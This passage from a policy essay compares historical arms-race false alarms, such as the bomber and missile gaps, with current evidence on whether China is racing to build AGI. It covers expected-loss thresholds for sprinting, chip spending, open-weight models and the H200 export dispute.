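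Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned late in 1944 that Germany no longer had a bomb programme to deter, and he resigned. According to Ellsberg, he was the only scientist who did, and officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why. Rotblat recalled in 1985 that he had also inferred from the Americans' slow progress, despite all their resources, that Germany was very unlikely to finish first. His colleagues could have made the same inference, but they kept working. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

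Belfield thinks the sprint may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. He speculates that without it, the bomb might have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, when the prospects for international control were better. This guess is hard to assess. The Soviet Union caught up by 1949 largely by spying on the Manhattan Project, so it would have been slower without an American bomb to copy, but another government could have started its own programme during that decade.

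### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s American intelligence had to judge the Soviet armed forces from rare glimpses. At an air show in 1955, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets probably flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20. Allowing for aircraft under repair, analysts concluded that the Soviets might have 40.

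Analysts also measured the floor space of Soviet bomber factories. They came to expect 500 Soviet bombers by 1961 against about 100 American ones, as the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled in the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. In an estimate of March 1956, which the CIA has since declassified, analysts reasoned that Soviet leaders would consider it essential to be able to attack America's nuclear forces. Because they would have to rely mainly on aircraft to do so, they would put a great deal of effort into long-range bombers. The analysts warned that Soviet leaders might choose missiles instead, and they did. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bison bombers.

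Belfield writes that the United States responded by building a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers. Some of that build-up cannot have been a response to the air show, since the B-47, the first American jet medium bomber, entered service in 1953. The scare faded once CIA economists worked out that Soviet factories could not be producing so many aircraft and the U-2 spy plane began bringing back photographs. By 1958 the forecasts were close to accurate.

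After the correction, nearly everyone in American intelligence still thought that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy America's forces in a first strike. According to Kaplan, analysts assumed that if the Soviets weren't building bombers, they must be building missiles, and the forecast of 500 stayed the same.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November a presidential commission's Gaither Report warned that the United States was falling behind. The danger was that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground and leave the country open to defeat or blackmail. According to a later *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the State Department, the Soviets would need 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 to be very confident of severely damaging the bomber bases.

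In late 1957, the CIA forecast that the Soviets would have 100 ICBMs in 1960, and Air Force intelligence forecast 500, according to Greg Thielmann in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Most of the forecasts stated what the Soviets could build if they tried, and the Pentagon didn't begin to present figures for what they probably would build until January 1960. The historian John Prados told the JFK Library panel that early in 1957, before Sputnik, the CIA had expected the Soviets to have one or a few working missiles in 1961, which was nearly right.

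Khrushchev encouraged the higher American estimates of Soviet missile numbers. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was whether Americans believed in Soviet power. He could also find out whether they did, because an American army officer with access to the secret estimates was spying for the Soviets.

In the United States the missile gap became an election issue. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy warned of a dangerous "missile-lag period". Early in 1960 Senator Stuart Symington, frustrated that the director of the CIA would not discuss the latest estimate, asked him to divide 36 by 12. By Prados's account, the next day's *New York Times* reported that the director had conceded a Soviet lead of three to one. The Air Force, whose budget depended on the threat, leaked its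 own high figures. President Eisenhower doubted the gap but could not explain why without revealing the U-2 flights.

#### How many missiles were there?

According to Belfield, an intelligence estimate of 7 June 1961 exposed the error by reporting just four Soviet ICBMs. He takes the figure from Ellsberg, who compared it with about 40 American missiles. The declassified estimates show that the error was corrected more gradually. The 1960 forecasts in the table come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

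| Date of estimate | Main estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 50 | 200 |
| 7 June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | At least 120 |
| 21 September 1961 | 10–25 | Agreed with the main estimate | About 50 |

The June estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), applied the phrase "two to four" to launch complexes, each of which could hold several launchers. Analysts still could not confirm the location of any launch site except the test range. They based the figure of 50 to 100 on their sense of the programme's pace and their judgement of how much they had probably missed.

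Satellite photographs then began to fill gaps in the evidence. On 6 September Cabell (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 6*, told the White House that the estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high". Two weeks later a new national estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), since published by the State Department, cut the number to between 10 and 25. Analysts thought that Plesetsk, the site Ellsberg named, might have as few as two launchers, though "four or more is also possible".

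Ellsberg was roughly right about the missiles. Air Power Australia's *RVSN Analysis* counts four launch pads at Plesetsk and two more at the test range, and RussianSpaceWeb dates two of the Plesetsk pads only to July 1961. But Prados said the number four never appeared in an American estimate of the Soviet force. The government learned in September that it had badly overestimated that force, but it did not learn that the force was almost nothing, and the Air Force never accepted even the September figure. Still, 25 Soviet launchers against about 40 American ones would have been a gap in America's favour.

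#### Was the Soviet Union racing?

Ellsberg thought the low count of Soviet missiles undermined the whole case for racing. The Soviets could have built many more in the years after their first test, so he concluded that Khrushchev had deliberately given up his only chance to build a first-strike force. Belfield similarly writes that the Soviets decided against an ICBM build-up in 1958.

The September estimate gives a different explanation. The first Soviet ICBM was reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely. According to Air Power Australia, the missile took nearly a day to prepare for launch. American analysts believed that in about 1958 Soviet leaders chose to deploy only a few while hurrying to develop a smaller replacement. The Soviets carried out 39 launches at the test range between January and mid-September 1961, mostly of new designs. In an estimate posted by The Black Vault, the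 United States counted 1,527 Soviet ICBM launchers by October 1972.

Russian records also give some support to Ellsberg's reading. The historian Timothy Naftali told the JFK Library panel that they show that Soviet leaders feared an American attack and were not seeking a first-strike capability. Late in 1959 Khrushchev decided to move money from the military to consumer goods. So the Americans were badly wrong about the pace of the Soviet programme and probably wrong about its purpose, but right that a large missile force was coming.

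#### What the Americans did next

Officials knew there was no missile gap well before the intelligence agencies settled on a number. Roswell Gilpatric, then deputy secretary of defense, told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that by February or March 1961 he and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had concluded that America was ahead. McNamara said so to reporters, which embarrassed the White House because the president had campaigned on the gap. Time reported in *The Missile Gap Flap* that the Republican Party's newspaper called the missile gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign".

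On 21 October Gilpatric announced American superiority in a speech that Kennedy had approved. Gilpatric later said that the Berlin crisis and talks with NATO allies had prompted it. Kennedy had a private channel to Khrushchev, but Naftali found no sign that anyone suggested using it. In his account, the public humiliation backfired. Khrushchev could no longer frighten the Americans with missiles he didn't have, so he put pressure on them around the world, which led to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Belfield says the Soviet test of the largest bomb in history, nine days after the speech, was part of the immediate response. That is doubtful, since Cabell had warned the White House in early September that the Soviets might test a record-size bomb.

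The United States went on to build 1,000 ICBMs anyway. Kennedy asked McNamara why it needed so many when the Soviets had so few. Naftali described the answer as political, in that nobody wanted to be blamed if the Soviets began a major programme the next day and pulled ahead four years later.

A similar alarm followed in the 1970s, when many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet strike could destroy their missiles in their silos. Pavel Podvig reports in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that some American projections at the time put the Soviet arsenal at as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. He concludes that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet missiles and that the window never existed.

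### Soviet biological weapons

Belfield's other example is a mistake by the Soviet leadership. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and the country destroyed its stocks. In 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet leadership believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed that they would cheat, which was partly why it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

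The public promise did not reassure the Soviet government, which would have broken the same promise itself. In a comment below his essay, Belfield also describes Soviet military and industrial interests that had a stake in the programme's growth and influenced how leaders saw the need for it. The false belief was probably only one of several causes, so correcting it might not have ended the programme.

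This case may be a closer parallel to the AI race than the missile gap is. The Soviets could not tell from photographs of a laboratory that nobody inside was making weapons. The United States and China would have the same difficulty verifying each other's promises not to rush to build AGI.

### Underestimates and accurate alarms

Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

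In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, tested the popular claim that the United States always exaggerated the Soviet threat. He compared 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, taken from the defense secretary's annual statements between 1962 and 1972, with what the Soviets had deployed by mid-1972. He concluded that the United States had underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer than the three years or so of the missile gap, when it overestimated Soviet ICBMs. Even during the gap, he pointed out, Americans had greatly underestimated the number of medium-range missiles aimed at Europe. By 1963 that error roughly cancelled out the ICBM overestimate.

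The CIA's own historians partly agree. Their *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* finds that in the 1960s the agencies underestimated the number of Soviet ICBM launchers by about as much as they had previously overestimated it. The later error was much smaller as a share of the Soviet force, which had grown enormously. The analysts had failed to see how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to match the United States.

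Wohlstetter's sample starts just after the missile gap and ends before the exaggerated forecasts that Podvig studied. American estimates of Soviet strategic forces were too high in the late 1950s, too low in the 1960s and too high again in the 1970s. Perhaps analysts overcorrected for their previous error each time, though three errors are too few to prove it.

Some alarms were accurate. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb warned that the Soviet Union would build one, and it did. Belfield also suggests that the states building dreadnought battleships before 1914 perhaps judged each other's programmes correctly. Neither case shows that a sprint was wise. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and someone could have agreed with them while fully expecting a Soviet bomb.

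### Why these cases give no base rate

Four or five false alarms do not show that most alarms are false. A reader of Belfield's essay objected that he had told two stories of overestimation at length and mentioned the opposite cases only briefly. Belfield agreed that he had not defined the full set of cases or shown that his were typical, and that he had picked them because they were mistakes. He meant them as a warning that such mistakes can happen, and thought that someone should study how often they do.

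To find a base rate, a historian would have to list every time a government seriously asked whether a rival was sprinting, including the times it correctly decided that the rival was not. Those correct decisions rarely leave a famous letter or a scandal. Suppose governments asked the question 100 times in the twentieth century, and in six cases sprinted when the rival was not sprinting. A book about those six cases would look the same whether governments judged the other 94 correctly or failed to notice rivals that were sprinting.

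The cases are also hard to classify. A historian could count the missile gap estimates as a false alarm about 1961, an underestimate of the medium-range force, or an early warning of the build-up that followed. Most of the cases involve the same two countries, and the same agencies repeated or overcorrected their own errors, so the cases are not independent evidence.

The histories are more useful for showing how false alarms arise than how often. In several of them, analysts lacked direct evidence, relied instead on an assumption about what a hostile state would want, and heard from people who benefited from high estimates. The same conditions in a debate about AI are a reason to check the claims being made, however common false alarms are.

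### When a false belief can justify a sprint

Another reader thought that Belfield was judging past decisions by what people learned later. In 1941 there was a real possibility that Hitler would get the bomb first, and the reader argued that American leaders and scientists made the right choice given what they knew. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right at the time, and that the decisions of 1939 to 1942 and 1957 to 1959 were defensible. He still advises people to be "highly confident" that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint.

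Simple arithmetic shows how demanding that advice is. Let *M* be the cost of a missed rival and *F* the cost of a false alarm, and let *p* be the probability that the rival is racing. A state that holds back expects to lose *pM*. A state that sprints expects to lose (1 − *p*)*F*. Sprinting is the better bet when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a racing rival does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the state should sprint once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the rival is racing. The policy could then be right even if most of the state's sprints turned out to be false alarms. If missing a racing rival does 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 1%. A threshold of 90%, which is closer to "highly confident", makes sense only if a false alarm does nine times as much harm as missing a racing rival.

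The Manhattan Project was easy to justify in 1941 because a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe, the project cost a small share of national income, and nobody could have put the chance of a German programme below a few percent. By the end of 1944 that chance was close to zero, so the original reason for the project had gone.

In the formula, a needless sprint only wastes resources, and sprinting removes the danger when the rival is racing. The second assumption makes sprinting look better than it is, because a state can sprint and still lose.

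#### If sprinting provokes the rival

Sprinting against a peaceful rival may provoke it to sprint too. Let the loss from a false alarm, *F*, be 1 and the loss from a miss, *M*, be 9, and suppose there is a 50% chance that sprinting provokes a race that adds a loss of 6. The expected loss from a false alarm rises from 1 to 4, and the threshold for sprinting rises from 10% to 4/13, or about 31%.

People disagree about how much the American buildup contributed to the Soviet one. At the JFK Library panel, Kaplan said that the 1,000 American missiles may have spurred the Soviets to match them, but that others think the Soviets would have built theirs anyway. The June 1961 estimate supports the second view, since analysts already expected the Soviets to want several hundred launchers within a few years. But they also expected the new American missiles to affect what the Soviets did after 1964.

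In the second part of his study, *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974), Wohlstetter attacked the idea that exaggerated fears drove American spending. By his figures, American budgets for strategic weapons fell from 1961 onwards, while the Soviet force was growing. He also noted that a large threat can discourage a response. McNamara, for example, argued against a full missile defence because the Soviets could easily overwhelm it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, has revived Wohlstetter's case against what it calls the "action-reaction" narrative. If Wohlstetter and the institute are right, the chance of provocation is well below the 50% in the example. A strong American lead could even discourage China from competing, if it convinced China that it could not catch up.

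A rival can respond to a build-up without copying it. After the Gilpatric speech, Khrushchev could not produce hundreds of missiles quickly, so he took more risks elsewhere, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis. An arms race theory based only on budgets would miss this kind of response.

#### If sprinting risks a shared disaster

Rushing to build AGI could also harm everyone if it led developers to lose control of what they built. The missile race posed a smaller version of this danger, because ICBMs left presidents only minutes to decide whether a warning of attack was real.

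Suppose sprinting adds a probability *d* of a disaster that costs *D*, whether or not the rival is racing. Sprinting is then worthwhile when

*p* > (*F* + *dD*) / (*F* + *M*).

With a disaster that costs 100 and a 2% added risk, *dD* is 2. These are the thresholds for *F* = 1 and *M* = 9:

| Effects of sprinting | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|
| Wastes resources if the rival isn't racing | 10% |
| May also provoke the rival | 31% |
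| Adds a 2% risk of disaster, without provocation | 30% |
| May provoke the rival and adds a 2% risk of disaster | 46% |

Without provocation, an added risk of 9% raises the threshold to 100%. At that threshold, the state should hold back even if it is certain that its rival is racing, because sprinting is as dangerous as the defeat it is meant to prevent.

The formula should include only the risk that the sprint adds. If a reckless rival is going to build the dangerous system anyway, a second sprint might add little. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead gives time for safety tests, so an American sprint could even lower the risk of disaster if China is racing. People who agree about China can therefore still disagree about sprinting, because those who accept his argument should use a negative number for *d* if China is racing, while those who think that two sprinting states will both cut corners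 should use a large positive one.

### What better intelligence is worth

In the simplest case, where *F* = 1, *M* = 9 and the threshold is 10%, a government that sees a 20% chance that its rival is racing will sprint. Its expected loss is 0.8, the 80% chance of a false alarm times the loss from one. A perfect spy would remove that loss, so one is worth up to 0.8 to the government, or 80% of the loss from a needless sprint.

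Real sources make mistakes. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time, whether or not the rival is racing. If it reports no race, the chance of a race falls from 20% to about 3%, and the government does better to hold back. Its expected loss across all possible reports is 0.26, so the source is worth 0.54, more than half the loss from a needless sprint. If the source is right 60% of the time, a report of no race lowers the chance to only about 14%, so the government sprints either way and the source is worth nothing.

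The stakes matter as much as the quality of the source. If missing a rival is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1%, and even a reassuring report from the 90% source cannot bring the estimate below that. A government that believes AI would give a decisive advantage will therefore tend to dismiss reassuring intelligence, which is reasonable given its assumptions.

Eisenhower ordered the CIA to find out by recruiting spies in the Soviet Union, photographing it from the air, and preparing satellites for the day when the Soviets could shoot the aircraft down. The satellites did more than any argument to end belief in the missile gap. Eisenhower could also have lowered *M* directly by making American forces harder to destroy. *Time* similarly called counting ICBMs a "meaningless drill in arithmetic" in 1961 for a country that did not plan to strike first. Such a country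 needed enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, however many the enemy had.

Intelligence is worth gathering only if the government will act on it. Belfield thinks that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one, and his cases support this. Only one scientist left Los Alamos because of the news about Germany, and the United States kept building up its missile force after learning that the gap used to justify the build-up did not exist. Some of this was inertia, but McNamara also had a reason to continue. Missiles took years to build, so a country that waited for proof of a Soviet build-up might have responded too late. The same worry applies to AI if a short lead could be decisive.

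A state's AI abilities may also be harder to check than its missiles. Missy Cummings, an AI expert cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that a state can easily fake progress in AI and so lead others to spend heavily on copying abilities that nobody has. Belfield suggests watching where a rival puts its computing power, how much its government spends, and whether its best researchers suddenly stop publishing. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but the images won't show whether the chips inside are training an AGI or running a shopping site.

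## Is China racing to build AGI?

In November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended an American sprint to AGI, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the Commission's annual report for evidence of this and described the results in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely found material on China's wish to lead in AI and withstand American restrictions, but nothing that supported Helberg's claim. Helberg did not answer a request for comment.

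Lovely's check shows only that the Commission published no case that the threat behind its top recommendation was real. Its report also confused ChatGPT with the models that run it and called OpenAI a model, so the omission may be due as much to inexperience with AI as to a wish to alarm. Lovely did not conclude that China wasn't racing, and Helberg could still have been right. There is now much more evidence on the question.

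### Four signs of a sprint

A state racing to build AGI would probably name AGI as a goal, concentrate money and computing power on the most advanced ("frontier") models, hide its progress, and accept extra risk to go faster. Each of these signs can also have a more ordinary cause.

| Sign | In a sprint | Without a sprint |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Leaders order officials to build AGI | Officials use the term loosely, or companies use it to attract investors |
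| Money and computing power | The state gathers chips and cash for a few frontier developers | The state subsidises chips and data centres for industry in general |
| Secrecy | Laboratories stop publishing on government orders | Companies keep models closed so that they can charge for them |
| Acceptance of risk | The state waives safety checks to save time | The state has weak rules because it sees little danger |

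A state hiding an AGI programme would not announce it, so Beijing's silence proves little about whether China has one. Spending and computing power are the most useful signs, because a huge cluster of chips is expensive to fake and hard to hide.

### What Chinese leaders say they want

In April 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published *An anon asks the question*, a debate between two invented speakers. The Believer thinks China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and the Skeptic doubts it.

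The Believer and the Skeptic first disagree about a phrase. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo, a committee of the Party's top leaders, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This can mean artificial general intelligence or, more modestly, general-purpose AI. The Believer argues that the leaders must have meant human-level AI, since everyone was talking about it at the time. The Skeptic cites a follow-up article in the *People's Daily*, the Party newspaper, in which the phrase means AI that can do many tasks instead of one. The Believer replies that this evidence is out of date, citing a February 2025 article in the same newspaper by Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI. Gao wrote that the world was passing from "weak" to "strong" AI.

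In August 2025 the government published its main AI policy, known as "AI Plus". China's State Council, in *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), told ministries and provinces to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants the "penetration rate" of AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.)

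The policy does not specify what the 70% is a share of, and the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that there is no guidance on how to measure it. The State Council's list of smart devices includes phones, computers, cars, robots, household appliances and wearables. If owning a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could get most of the way to the target as people replace their old phones. If 70% of companies must have agents doing real work, the target is very ambitious. Either way, the target is for how many people or firms use AI, and a country could reach it without building a more capable model.

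AGI itself entered a national plan in March 2026. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI in the new Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities for 2026 to 2030. One passage calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", using the same ambiguous Chinese term. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* interprets "exploring" as a hedge. Beijing may doubt that making today's models larger is the only way to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea.

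The online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out that AGI got less than half a sentence in the plan's 140 pages. A commenter replied that half a sentence can still matter, because a five-year plan sets the state's top priorities and usually affects who gets promoted. Even so, leaders who expected AGI to settle the balance of power would probably have written more, unless they were hiding their plans. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country that had just produced seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models.

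Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the fullest case on the other side. It traces the idea of general AI from the national plan of 2017 to a Politburo session in April 2025, where Xi urged his colleagues to "win the advantage" in AI. It also treats AI Plus as a plan for AGI. That reading is a stretch, because the policy's sections on models and computing power never mention AGI. The argument works only if ordinary agents and large models count as AGI, in which case almost any government with an AI policy is racing to build it.

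Jamestown argues more convincingly that China can spread AI and advance it at the same time. Adoption brings in money and political support, which can help sustain frontier research. AI Plus also calls for better chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which would be useful for training AGI. China's enthusiasm for factory robots is therefore only weak evidence that it has no interest in AGI.

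### Where the money and chips go

China spends heavily on AI but spreads the money widely. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years. The Believer in the ChinaTalk debate calls this a serious commitment. The Skeptic points out that it amounts to $28 billion a year, against the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, an American data centre project. The Chinese money also has to cover robots, biomanufacturing, new materials and low-altitude aircraft. Alibaba's record investment of $52.4 billion over three years averages $17.5 billion a year, compared with the $77.8 billion Amazon spent in 2024.

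China also spread its AI chips across many small data centres, and a good number sat underused. By one estimate, it added more than a million chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, the scale that American companies were building. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did fund projects labelled AGI, but they aimed at data centres of just 1,024 chips.

The Believer answers that China would build the big clusters if American export controls didn't keep it from getting the chips. The Chinese state had put $47 billion into the third round of a fund for its chip industry. The Skeptic replies that China would want its own chips for its economy and armed forces anyway. That seems right, and it means we can't use spending on chip factories to distinguish a race to build AGI from ordinary industrial policy.

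These figures date from early 2025, and some of what the Skeptic found missing has since appeared. ChinaTalk saw no sign then of a "whole nation" effort to centralise resources. *Xi Jinping calls AI epoch-making*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Xi called for a "whole-of-nation" approach in early 2026, though to bottlenecks in the technology industry, not to AGI. In the Five-Year Plan, China promises "extraordinary measures" for technological self-reliance. Huawei now has a system that links up to 8,192 of its chips into one logical computer, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). China is getting better at building what a sprint to AGI would need. But in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati still expected the planners to back a broad set of AI technologies, including robots and humanoids.

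### Secrecy and open models

Many of China's leading models are open-weight, so anyone can download, alter and run them. An article in *Foreign Policy*, reprinted in Russian by Minval, reports that seven of the nine most popular models on the platform OpenRouter in mid-September 2026 were Chinese. In a July 2026 speech Xi committed China to open source, though the panel on ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* questioned whether the commitment would last and included full nationalisation among its scenarios for Chinese AI. Releasing models openly is unlike the Manhattan Project, which was secret. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet in either country like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

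Chinese companies also have commercial motives for releasing their models openly. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, Alibaba released its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud business, while DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. ByteDance keeps Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, closed. A company could release an older model and keep its next one closed, and if its motives changed, it might stop releasing models without any order from Beijing.

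The Washington Times (2025) reported that Michael Kuiken, a member of the Commission that proposed the American sprint, assumes the best Chinese AI is "behind the curtain". "We should assume that at all times," he said. This is a sensible precaution for a defence planner, and American companies also have models they haven't released. But the assumption is poor evidence of a race, because someone who always makes it would do so whatever China published.

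### Caution and haste

Baidu had a demo of its ERNIE chatbot ready in March 2023 but had to wait months for the government to finish its rules and grant a licence before opening it to the public. ChinaTalk's Skeptic takes this as proof that Beijing will slow AI down to keep control. But The Cipher Brief argues that government review before release helps China put models to use faster than the United States, where the military can take more than a year to certify one.

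These checks apply when a company wants to offer a model to the public. A laboratory could train a far more dangerous system and use it internally without undergoing them, so slow licensing does not rule out a fast private programme.

The Five-Year Plan calls for safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but the only specific risks it lists are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) quotes the head of a Chinese cybersecurity company warning that agents increase security risks to society. Loss of control is the danger most relevant to AGI, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* reports that China has national safety standards that explicitly cover it.

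In a case from August 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu delayed releasing its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because it worried about the model's hacking abilities. It then published the weights, knowing it could never recall them. Within days, according to an article reprinted by Minval, a developer had posted a version with the safeguards removed. Zhipu took a real risk to spread its model, which is a different aim from reaching AGI first.

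### Party, ministries, army and companies

China includes several groups with different goals. The Party leadership talks mostly about growth, industry and control. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who leads the Party's science and technology commission, has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses this as diplomacy, and may be right.

Ministries often interpret the leaders' phrases loosely when turning them into programmes. The industry ministry that funded AGI projects listed AGI alongside the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces. Its policy area now includes a plan for AI in manufacturing that will select 1,000 model companies, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*.

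City and provincial governments have gone further than the central government. In 2020 Beijing's city government helped to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which tries to build agents with the core mental abilities of a human. Anhui and Shanghai also have AGI programmes. These efforts are the closest thing to a public Chinese AGI effort, but their detailed plans favour healthcare, city management and self-driving cars, and much of the research is on robots and brain-inspired systems rather than ever larger models.

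Janes, a defence publisher, reports that China's Five-Year Plan prioritises a military shift to "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI, autonomous weapons and networked information. This shift could be part of an ordinary arms race even if nobody in the army cared about AGI.

Some Chinese companies openly want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has called it "our destination", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called it the only thing worth doing in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, but the clearest statement of that goal comes from Wu, who runs a company and speaks to investors. But Robin Li of Baidu thinks today's best AI is far from AGI, and 01.AI has retreated from building foundation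 models.

ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case, especially about the government, and that the Believer's strongest argument was the momentum after DeepSeek's success. A year later, High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) described the same split, with technology leaders talking openly about AGI while policymakers showed little interest in racing to build it. Evidence since then also indicates that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI but that the Chinese state, as far as outsiders can see, is not racing to do so.

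That should only partly reassure Washington. The American effort is also led by companies, so a race between companies could produce AGI while neither government was focused on it. China may also be planning to build AGI second. In a comment appended to Lovely's article, Gwern relayed the impressions of Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk who had met Chinese officials, investors and researchers in 2024. Hsu found no interest in an arms race, partly because of a "quiet confidence" that China could let the Americans go first, then copy the result and sell it more cheaply. These are one person's impressions, but if they are accurate, China could start late and move fast, much as Aschenbrenner fears.

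### The United States by the same signs

American officials come much closer to stating the goal. In June 2026, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* played recordings of two cabinet members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep a substantial American lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Both were talking about AI generally and did not mention AGI.

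American investment in AI is mostly private, and much of it goes to frontier models. The Cipher Brief puts the commitments of American technology companies at more than $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027. American developers are more secretive than Chinese ones. Their leading models are closed, though Meta and Nvidia release open ones. The US government has begun to intervene. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended worldwide access to two of its most advanced models to comply with sudden export restrictions, according to an article reprinted by Minval. To address risk, members of Congress have proposed laws requiring developers to include a way to shut down their models, but the version that reached the Senate stalled.

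#### The H200 sales

The sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China fits poorly with an all-out race. In December 2025, President Trump relaxed the 2022 export controls and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is good enough to train modern frontier models. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the conditions added in January. Sales to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the chips faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

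By May 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, or about 750,000 in total (Khaleej Times, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). A government that believed the first country to build AGI could dictate terms to the rest would be very unlikely to let its rival buy that many.

Washington had a competitive reason to allow chip sales to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have concluded that a ban was pushing China to develop its own chips faster. Selling an older chip while holding back the newest might slow that work and preserve the American lead. This makes sense in a long competition over technology, but much less if AGI is a few years away and decisive, because the chips would then help China when it mattered most.

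No chips had arrived by May because Chinese companies held off after guidance from their government. Later, several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 each, but around 600,000 were still in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Beijing was restricting imports to make its companies buy Chinese processors. ChinaTalk's Believer had predicted that China would build huge clusters if it could get the chips. When the chips became available, the government kept most of them out, which a state racing to build AGI would be unlikely to do.

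The Believer could reply that a state preparing for a long race would avoid relying on a supplier its rival controls. Events gave that worry some support. On 16 November the United States moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. The next day Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). So the import limits are evidence against a Chinese sprint over the next year or two, but we can infer little from them about a slower effort to reach AGI with Chinese chips.

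### What Beijing believes about the Americans

China can make the same mistakes about the United States. Outsiders know little about what Chinese leaders believe in private, and state media print what the Party wants people to read, but some beliefs come up repeatedly.

Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had asked for talks on AI because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They cited China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries. They also expected more American restrictions, which they thought would only make China more self-sufficient.

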